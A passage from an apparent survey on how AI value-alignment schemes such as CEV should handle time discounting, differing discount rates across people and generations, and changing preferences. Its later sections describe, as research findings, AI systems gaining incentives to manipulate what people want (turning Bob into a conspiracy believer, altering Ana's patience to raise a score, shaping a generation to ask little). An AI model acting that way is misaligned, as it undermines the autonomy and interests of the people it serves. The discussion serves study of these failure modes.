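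This critique is strongest against someone who claims to uncover Ana's true preference. Yudkowsky doesn't quite claim that, because he asks what people would come to want, which need not already be in their heads, and he accepts that different possible futures of the hunter-gatherer Fred would probably design different AIs. Infante and colleagues also allow that a model with a far-sighted and a short-sighted part may suit drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. Fighting one's own impatience in this way is evidence of a conflicting wish, so the critique applies better to people who discount and don't mind doing so.

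In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns how well their attitudes fit together. He uses this distinction to argue that purification can aim at coherent preferences without assuming an inner agent who already has them. This answers the psychological objection but does little to settle whether discounting would survive, because a steady 5% rate is as coherent as a zero rate.

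### Explaining the preference away

An evolutionary debunking argument, which is meant to undermine an attitude by explaining where it came from, could break this tie. Greene suggests, much as the defender did, that sensitivity to nearness may have evolved as a rough guide to probability. If so, people would feel that sooner is better whether or not nearness matters in itself, so the feeling is no evidence that it does. Someone who learned this under the "knew more" clause would have a reason to stop trusting the feeling, even if they had no hidden patient self.

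Callender doubts the evolutionary explanation. He asks how often our ancestors faced a clear choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and what period natural selection was supposed to act on, since people discount over both seconds and decades. Such theories often describe a "hot" emotional system that overrides a cool rational one, but Callender notices no excitement when he chooses his pension investments. These doubts affect how much of human discounting the explanation can cover, but they don't rule out an evolved habit that began with food and now influences other choices.

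A harder problem for debunking is that having a cause doesn't discredit a value. Yudkowsky himself writes that every moral statement anyone makes has a physical explanation, and that the explanation does not devalue what the statement is about. Anyone who wants to debunk discounting therefore has to show that its cause had nothing to do with whether nearness matters. That argument works against a person who says, "It just seems to me that nearness is a reason," but less well against someone who only says that they want relief sooner, because a want doesn't have to be evidence of anything.

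Podgorski leaves debunking out of his survey, but he says that because the other arguments are weak, it matters more whether intuitions about time are trustworthy. He says psychologists have studied people's time biases and their causes, but not whether people judge those biases rational. The psychologists' findings are therefore only indirect evidence about whether people would endorse their impatience after reflection.

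### People who have already thought about it

The best available substitute for an extrapolated person may be someone who has spent years thinking about discounting. Greene argues that such people tend towards neutrality. Early economists such as William Stanley Jevons wanted future pleasures to influence us as much as present ones, after allowing for uncertainty. Later economists decided that they should not criticise the content of preferences. Greene suggests that they still disliked time preference and attacked it in the only way their method allowed, by calling some forms of it inconsistent. He takes the fact that this dislike persisted as some evidence for neutrality.

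The early economists' disapproval of time preference is weaker evidence against discounting than it first appears. According to Callender, most of them considered time preference a character flaw that was especially common among the labouring classes, and Jevons also attributed it to the Irish. They may have disapproved of impatience partly because they disliked the people they associated with it.

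Reflection has also led some careful people away from neutrality, including Koopmans, Mogensen and Lloyd, although Mogensen and Lloyd set limits that rule out ordinary exponential rates over long periods. Nordhaus and Stern both chose discount rates for climate policy far below those that people show in everyday choices about money, but their rates differ enough to reverse decisions about the next few centuries.

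This evidence suggests that reflection would lower most people's discount rates, but it is weak evidence that the rates would reach zero. People who choose to study discounting are unusual, and they have read much of the same literature. Many of them were also asking what a society should do, so their conclusions may not reflect what they would want for their own lives. Surveys of experts have the same limits, and surveys of the public mostly record what people think before they reflect.

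According to *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, recent experiments suggest that pure time preferences vary more from person to person than researchers had thought, at least if preferences about past events are purer than those about future ones. CEV acts only where extrapolated wishes agree, so this variation matters even if reflection lowers most people's discount rates. Suppose that after reflection a third of people discount at 0% a year, a third at 1% and a third at 3%. All of them would choose 40 hours of relief in thirty years over 10 hours now, so the AI could act. If the 40 hours came in three hundred years, only the first third would choose them.

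### Wishes far from present ones

Yudkowsky's draft rules gave distant wishes less influence, and were stricter about wishes to do something than wishes to prevent something. Suppose it is 80% likely that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He wanted it to be easy for distant selves to warn us but hard for them to direct us. The rules would also require more agreement to steer humanity into one narrow future than to rule one out.

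Whether a wish to stop discounting is distant depends on the person. The idea that next year's pain matters as much as today's takes one sentence to explain, so anyone who agrees on hearing it has a wish for neutrality at short distance. The defender of discounting had heard the case for neutrality and still disagreed. If he would agree only after years of study, his wish would be at medium distance. Yudkowsky thinks a friend should accept the answer of someone who has heard the argument and still disagrees, but he allows an AI to extrapolate further.

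The rule would also treat the consequences of neutrality unequally, because it gives distant wishes more power as warnings than as instructions. Suppose most people would give up discounting only after long education. Their distant wishes could still block a plan that made life slightly easier now and ruined it for people in 2300, but they would have much less power to make people today give up a fifth of their income for those people's benefit. The AI would protect the far future from serious damage without demanding great sacrifices for it. Many people might welcome that result, but it would come from how the rule treats distant wishes, not from any view about time.

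Yudkowsky later moved the rule out of CEV's starting design and into a list of features that might suit a pleasant future society. He worried that such rules would create too much inertia. If every change had to be a compromise with people's present wishes, it would be hard to move far from the programmers' first solution, and hardest of all to remove the requirement to compromise. He now wanted a strong enough agreement to be able to rewrite the procedure completely.

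The change matters for discounting. Suppose people's present wishes favour a rate of 5% and their extrapolated wishes strongly agree on zero. Under the draft rule, the AI might choose an intermediate rate, perhaps 2%, which would still give someone living three centuries from now only about 0.2% of full weight. Without the rule, the AI could adopt the rate of zero. It could also keep discounting if the extrapolated wishes agreed on that instead.

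### Rates that designers choose

The defender complained that fixing a discount rate of zero would impose one person's morality on everyone else. Leaving out the discount settles a disputed question, as adding one would, because the choice decides which treatment Ana gets. This holds even if zero is seen as the absence of a rate, though zero needs less explanation than 4% or 5%.

To decide what to build into an AI, Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were building one and sincerely wanted to avoid a moral mistake, and then follows that advice himself. A time neutralist would tell a designer who discounts at 5% not to write that rate into the AI, so by this test the neutralist should not write in a rate of zero either. Yudkowsky's 2008 post clearly opposes pure discounting, but his 2004 essay gives him a reason to keep that view out of the starting design, since he wrote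 there that if he dared to set down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong.

Designers would still influence the discount rate if they left it to extrapolation. As Yudkowsky writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Someone has to choose whose wishes to extrapolate, how long the imagined reflection lasts, and whether a desire that people are ashamed of still counts. A designer who disliked discounting could adjust these settings until the extrapolated rate was zero. Yudkowsky calls this gerrymandering, and he would allow programmers a total of about three attempts at a workable procedure. The important difference from fixing the rate directly is that a later step of the extrapolation can correct a bad setting, but not a rate that the designers have put beyond its reach.

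This defence will not satisfy someone who thinks that discounting other people's lives is unjust regardless of what anyone would want. On that view, asking the present generation to decide is like asking slaveholders to vote on slavery. Yudkowsky discusses a similar worry, that the majority might be cruel, and admits that CEV doesn't rule this out. He would let programmers switch the machine off, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the result, but he would not let them rewrite it.

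Designers still have to choose a discount rate for the AI to use until the extrapolation is finished, and the effects of a wrong choice can't be fully reversed. An AI that starts with 5% may use up resources that later people needed before it learns that the rate should be zero. If it starts with zero and the answer is 5%, it can still spend what it has saved, but some of the people who went without will be dead. Yudkowsky advises leaving options open on questions that humanity has not yet decided. An AI that followed this advice would postpone large, permanent trades between present and future people where it could. The decision about Ana's health budget can't wait, because she is in pain this week.

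## Weighing the preferences of people and selves at different times

Even if reflection left everyone with the same discount function, people living at different times would disagree about which years matter most, because each measures delays from their own present. An AI that serves many people, or one person for many years, needs a rule for combining these views.

### The present-moment parameter

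The LessWrong commenter who defended basic discounts compared people's values to computer programs. Two people can have the same program and still want different things, because some of its terms, such as "me" and "now" (the present-moment parameter), refer to something different for each of them. For example, if Ana and Bea each care most about themselves, their values have the same form but favour different people.

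Suppose Ana, in 2030, and her granddaughter, in 2100, both discount by 5% a year. Ana would rather prevent 10 hours of someone's pain in 2040 than 100 hours in 2100, because after discounting she counts them as 6.0 and 2.8 hours. Her granddaughter will probably wish Ana had prevented the 100 hours instead. She would agree with Ana if she extended her own discount curve backwards, as in the Bruno case, because she would then give an hour of pain in 2040 about 22 times the weight of an hour in 2100.

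An AI can combine different people's "me" terms by giving each person equal weight, but the commenter thought it would be a mistake to give every "now" equal weight too. He wanted the weights to move forward in time, so that an AI acting in 2100 would mainly serve the people alive then. It would give 2110 somewhat less weight and 2200 much less, because that is how the people of 2100 will feel about those years. He expected them to find this reasonable, since the AI would give 2200 more weight as that year approached.

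If the AI only starts considering the people of 2200 in 2190, it will be too late to prevent some harms to them. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021), a review of how governments should discount, cites climate research finding that a pulse of carbon dioxide still has about 80% of its peak effect on temperature a century later. What the AI does about emissions in 2100 will therefore affect the people of 2200.

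The AI's goal would also change as time passed. Suppose people in 2030 want a forest to stand forever, but the AI predicts that people in 2100 will want to clear it for housing. Under its 2030 weights, the AI has a reason to prevent itself from clearing the forest later, much as an AI with Ana's hyperbolic discount has a reason to freeze that discount. Designers would have to remove that reason, and they couldn't do so just by telling the AI to maximise the total satisfaction of each year's people in their own year, because that total weights every year equally and so contains no discount between generations.

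### Who is in CEV's starting group

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) defines the present as the moment the AI starts and does not update it, so people born later depend on the wishes of those alive at that moment. Yudkowsky thinks the trillions or more people who may live later could matter far more than the billions alive today, but that at least some of the key decisions rightfully belong to the present generation.

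The starting group can change its own membership. In Yudkowsky's example, a majority might decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round, and it could admit people as they are born in the same way. He also thought that if the extrapolated wishes of 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish, that 80% might rewrite the procedure to exclude the other 20%. The unborn are in a weaker position than that 20%, since they aren't in the first round.

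In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects to making one group's interests depend on whether another group cares about them. His example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that extrapolates only men's wishes. After enough reflection, men might want to give women's interests equal weight. Most people would still reject the proposal if they could include everyone instead, because women would suffer if men turned out not to care enough. Moret makes this argument on behalf of animals and possible digital minds, but future people face the same risk if the AI extrapolates only the wishes of people alive now. Including future people is harder because there is no fixed list of people who will live in 2100, and the AI's own actions will affect who is born and what they want.

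The designs differ most clearly if people in 2030 still care little about their successors after extrapolation.

| Design | What the AI does in 2030 | What the AI does in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that move forward | Mainly serves people alive in 2030 | Mainly serves people alive in 2100, with whatever is left |
| CEV with the same group throughout | Mainly serves people alive in 2030 | Still does what the people of 2030 would want |
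| CEV whose first group admits later people | Mainly serves people alive in 2030 | Also serves people alive in 2100, with whatever is left |

None of these designs protects the unborn from the people of 2030. At a discount rate of 5%, the AI would save a resource for 2100 only if the resource could relieve more than 36 times as much pain then. Moving weights at least guarantee the people of 2100 control over the AI once they are alive, whereas under CEV they have control only if the first group grants it.

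Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Many would be horrified that federal law had ended slavery in every state, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. This is a good argument against letting the people of 2030 govern 2100. But he also guesses that they would want a permanent bill of rights that bound later generations even if they changed their minds. An AI that shifted weight to later people's preferences as time passed would let the people of 2100 repeal it.

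### Combining different discount rates

People alive at the same time also differ in how steeply they discount. The commenter wasn't sure whether this needed a rule of its own, but a simple average already causes trouble. Suppose an AI serves an impatient person with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and a patient one with a factor of 0.99, and gives them equal weight. The group's weight for a benefit t years away is then

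(0.9^t + 0.99^t) / 2

| Years ahead | Impatient person's weight | Patient person's weight | Group's weight | Group's factor for the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.945 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.965 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.990 |

The impatient person hardly cares what happens in fifty years, so the patient one has nearly all the influence over the group's preferences about that time. The group's discount rate therefore falls as the delay grows, even though each member discounts exponentially.

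Suppose the group can have either 100 units in year 50 or 104 in year 51. At the start it prefers the 104, because 104 × 0.989 is about 103. By year 50 it prefers the 100, because 104 × 0.945 is about 98. The switch happens in year 42. Neither member has changed their mind, since the impatient one always wanted the 100 and the patient one always wanted the 104.

In 2015 the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that if a group's members discount at different rates and no single member decides everything, the group cannot always respect its members' unanimous preferences and keep to its plans while also meeting Koopmans's conditions of independence and continuity.

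Stéphane Zuber had reached a related result in 2011. He showed that a group can respect unanimity, ignore the past and keep to its plans only under strict conditions. For its preferences to be stationary as well, every member must have the same constant discount rate.

Millner and Heal point out that Jackson and Yariv's result also depends on the group combining its members' preferences in the same way every year. The group can be consistent if it instead multiplies each person's weight by that person's own discount factor each year. In the example, the impatient person's share of the weight falls from 50% to 0.8% by year 50, and the group still wants the 104 at that point.

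This keeps to the terms of the original bargain, though it may look unfair to the impatient person. Impatient people have the most say in the early years, which are the years they care about most. Millner and Heal therefore think a fixed group has no good reason to keep its members' weights constant. They find constant weights more reasonable when the members change. If the weights shifted instead, an impatient person born in 2080 would have almost no influence, just because an impatient person in 2030 had already exercised it.

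"Equal weight" is also ambiguous. One unit of benefit a year forever is worth 100 units to the patient person and 10 to the impatient one, so the patient person's preferences dominate a simple sum. One remedy is to rescale their values so that a steady benefit has the same total for both. The impatient person then starts with ten times as much weight, and the group's first yearly factor is 0.908 instead of 0.945, but the preference reversal remains. Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique proposed in 2018 to consider a range of weights and judge each plan by the weights least favourable to it. This avoids choosing a single set of weights but still requires choosing the range.

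### Committees, voters and future generations

A group could also accept that its preferences will change and plan accordingly. Millner and Heal studied a series of committees, each of which decides only how much to consume in its own period and predicts what later committees will do. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption, the committees together behave like one person with a constant discount rate. For a group made up of the two people above, the discount factor would be about 0.982. Each committee could get an outcome it prefers to this one, but only through a plan that later committees would abandon.

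Jackson and Yariv showed that when a committee votes between whole consumption plans, the votes tend to go in circles, with a majority preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If the members instead vote each year on that year's consumption alone, they arrive at the plan that the member with the median discount rate would choose. Millner and Heal found that a majority always prefers this plan to the one the committee would reach by adding up its members' preferences.

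In 2018 Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke restored consistency by counting future generations' preferences directly. Their planner discounts exponentially and must prefer one plan to another whenever everyone alive now or later does. They proved that if people's tastes differ enough that nobody's utility function is just a combination of other people's, the planner must be more patient than every individual.

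If Ana has a discount factor of 0.99, the planner gives next year's benefit to people like her 0.99 times the weight of this year's, because that is how much Ana cares about it. The planner also counts the preferences of people like Ana who will be alive next year and will give that benefit full weight, so the planner's factor must exceed 0.99. The same reasoning applies to every other kind of person. If everyone has the same utility function, the planner only has to be more patient than the least patient individual.

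The theorem assumes that later people should have a say, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks an AI should answer only to people now alive. In effect, it shows what follows from enlarging the group whose preferences CEV starts from.

Antony Millner's 2020 model starts with planners who disagree about the right discount rate. Each accepts that they may change their mind, and gives some weight now to the views they may later hold. However much they disagree about the near future, they all arrive at the same discount rate for the very distant future. When Millner applied the model to economists' recommended discount rates, even a 2.5% yearly chance of changing one's view removed much of the disagreement about long delays. The model assumes that planners respect their possible later views, but Yudkowsky's opponent in the argument about a zero rate might admit that he could change his mind without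 wanting an AI to act on that possibility today.

Millner and Heal conclude from these approaches that discount rates for the distant future should probably be very low. But the simple average is a worrying way to reach this result, because an AI that averaged people's discount functions would let the most patient people decide about the distant future, whatever everyone else thought. If a million people discount by 5% a year and one person does not discount at all, that one person outweighs the million for benefits more than about 270 years away. CEV would not treat this as agreement.

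### Rewards that depend on the past

The same difficulty arises when an AI combines several goals with different discount rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates it with someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, while a day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9.

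| Plan | Combined value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the calculation is the same, so this person plays again and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proved that no reward function that depends only on the current situation can avoid this in general. The theorem assumes the standard axioms of expected utility and time consistency. It also assumes that the AI is indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good by each of its goals, that every goal has some influence, and that the method has to work for any set of goals. The problem disappears if all the goals have the same discount factor.

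The solution is to let the weights depend on what has already happened. After each day, the AI multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working every day from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the AI goes to work as planned. It only has to remember one extra number for each goal.

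These are the same shifting weights that make Millner and Heal's group consistent, and they have the same drawback: the preferences of the first day decide everything that follows. Pitis finds this unacceptable over long periods, because later generations should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. The proposed compromise, "historical discounting", mixes the old weights with those of the current generation at every step, with a number η between 0 and 1 setting the share of the old weights. The first generation decides everything if η = 1, while each generation uses only its own weights if η = 0.

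Pitis tested this on a version of the example in which people gradually come to prefer playing only once every ten days. With η = 0, the outcome is worth 2.64 by the first day's standard. With η = 0.9, it is worth 3.11, or 97% of the best possible 3.20. The AI plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day, as people prefer by then. This resembles the commenter's moving weights, except that earlier wishes fade instead of vanishing.

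But the people of the first day lose little from the compromise only because they discount the future, so they hardly care about the distant years that others take over. Someone who cared equally about all future years could lose a great deal.

### Past, present and future desires

A person's desires can also change for reasons unrelated to discounting. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished between what people want now for the present, what they want now for a later time, and what they will want at that later time. In his account, a prudent person satisfies present desires about the present and later desires about the later time. If Ana does not care in 2030 about being in pain in 2060, but will care very much then, Hare's rule favours the later desire and therefore the treatment that spares her 40 hours.

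Hare's rule ignores any desire that was about the future when the person had it, such as an old ambition. Derek Parfit examined such desires in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some are conditional on the person still having them when the time comes. Someone who wants to go swimming tonight, for example, usually wants this only if they will still feel like it then. Other desires are unconditional, as when a young man wants to be a poet whatever he comes to want later. If he loses this ambition in middle age, it is hard to believe that he still has a reason to write poems. But anyone who thinks the timing of a desire makes no difference to its importance has to explain why his old ambition should count for less than a future one.

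*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adapts this case for an AI assistant. In its version, Derek wants above all to become a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he hasn't tried. The assistant could encourage him, but once he becomes a poet, he will hate it. If the assistant serves his original desires, it should push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will be miserable at every later moment.

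### When the AI can influence what people want

Derek's assistant would cause the change in his desires. Carroll and colleagues represent this possibility with a set of reward functions, one for each state of mind a person could be in. The AI's actions affect both the world and the person's state of mind. Designers then have to choose which state of mind's reward function to use to evaluate each action.

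In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and doesn't want the AI to show him any. If it shows him some anyway, he will become a believer and want more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth +100.

| Preferences the AI serves | If Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories | If Bob starts out as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| His initial ones | It leaves him alone | It keeps him a believer, and draws him back if he loses interest |
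| His current ones at each step | It makes him a believer if it plans at least three steps ahead | It keeps him a believer |
| His final ones | It makes him a believer, even if it plans only one step ahead | It keeps him a believer |

If the AI serves Bob's initial preferences, it protects him in the middle column but traps him in the last one. If it serves his current or final preferences, it has a reason to change him into someone easier to please. In both columns, his final self approves of what the AI did.

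An AI could manipulate a discount rate in the same way. Suppose designers score an AI by how highly Ana values her own future. The AI could raise its score by changing how patient she is, without changing what will happen to her. If she expects to be spared 40 hours of pain in thirty years, making her more patient raises the score, because that relief counts as 8.6 hours to her now at a discount rate of 5% but 29.6 hours at 1%. If she instead expects to suffer 40 hours of pain that nobody can prevent, making her less patient raises the score, because at a rate of 10% the pain would count as only 1.7 hours.

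How far ahead the AI looks also affects whether it has an incentive to change someone's preferences. If leaving Bob alone is worth 0, an AI that serves his current preferences over an infinite horizon gains by influencing him whenever its own discount factor exceeds 0.5. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that if a permanent change in someone's preferences would raise their average long-run reward, an AI that looks far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause it.

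Making the AI short-sighted does not solve the problem. Clickbait attracts readers immediately but later makes them trust the website less, so an AI that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that also considers later effects may not.

Carroll and colleagues also examine five other goals. One judges the AI by the preferences that the person would have had without it. This goal doesn't stop the assistant from pushing Derek into poetry, and it gives up the chance to help people improve their preferences. Another, in which they include CEV, relies on one specially chosen set of preferences. Serving such preferences may turn the actual person into someone who rejects them, as happens to Derek.

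The most cautious of the proposed goals allows the AI to act only if, in every state of mind the person could reach, they would consider the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. It also rules out any passing plan that the person would judge worse than another passing plan in at least one state of mind and better in none. For Bob, the only plan that passes is to do nothing.

Another difficulty is that the rule's result depends on what Ana has already booked. In her choice between 10 hours of relief in 2050 and 15 hours in 2065, if she has no booking, both options pass because all her selves prefer either one to no treatment, and the rule does not choose between them. If she is booked for 2065, the AI may not switch her to 2050, because her 2030 self would object. If she is booked for 2050, the AI may not switch her to 2065, because her 2040 self would object.

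Carroll and colleagues assumed that the AI knew everyone's possible preferences and how they would change, so better information would not remove the conflict. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a general theory of whose wishes count.

### Real change, noise and influence

An AI that observes actual people also has to decide whether their preferences have changed at all. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six questions came up repeatedly, and participants changed their answers to these 6% to 20% of the time on average, more often when the choice was hard.

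Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time and consider fewer facts about the patients, while others appeared to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but it cannot reliably tell these apart from choices alone. They did not study discounting, but the same problem would arise if Ana discounted by 5% in one session and 3% in the next. An AI that always followed her latest answer might cancel a treatment because she had slept badly.

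Asking her again may also change her answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question instead of recalling ones they already have. For example, people like a medical treatment better when its results are given as survival rates than as the equivalent death rates. The paper concludes that alignment should be about governing how an AI changes people's preferences over time, and that people should be able to endorse those changes on reflection. This addresses the manipulation of Bob more directly than a rule about which of his selves to obey. But if the AI has influenced how he reflects, his endorsement is weak evidence that the change was good.

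The problem grows when an AI serves a whole population. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this line of work from single users to societies, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions, social networks and differences between people. If an AI whose discount weights move forward in time starts work in 2030, by 2100 it will have spent seventy years teaching, advising and entertaining the people it is about to serve. It could make its later task easier by raising a generation that asks for little, or one that does not care what happens in 2200.
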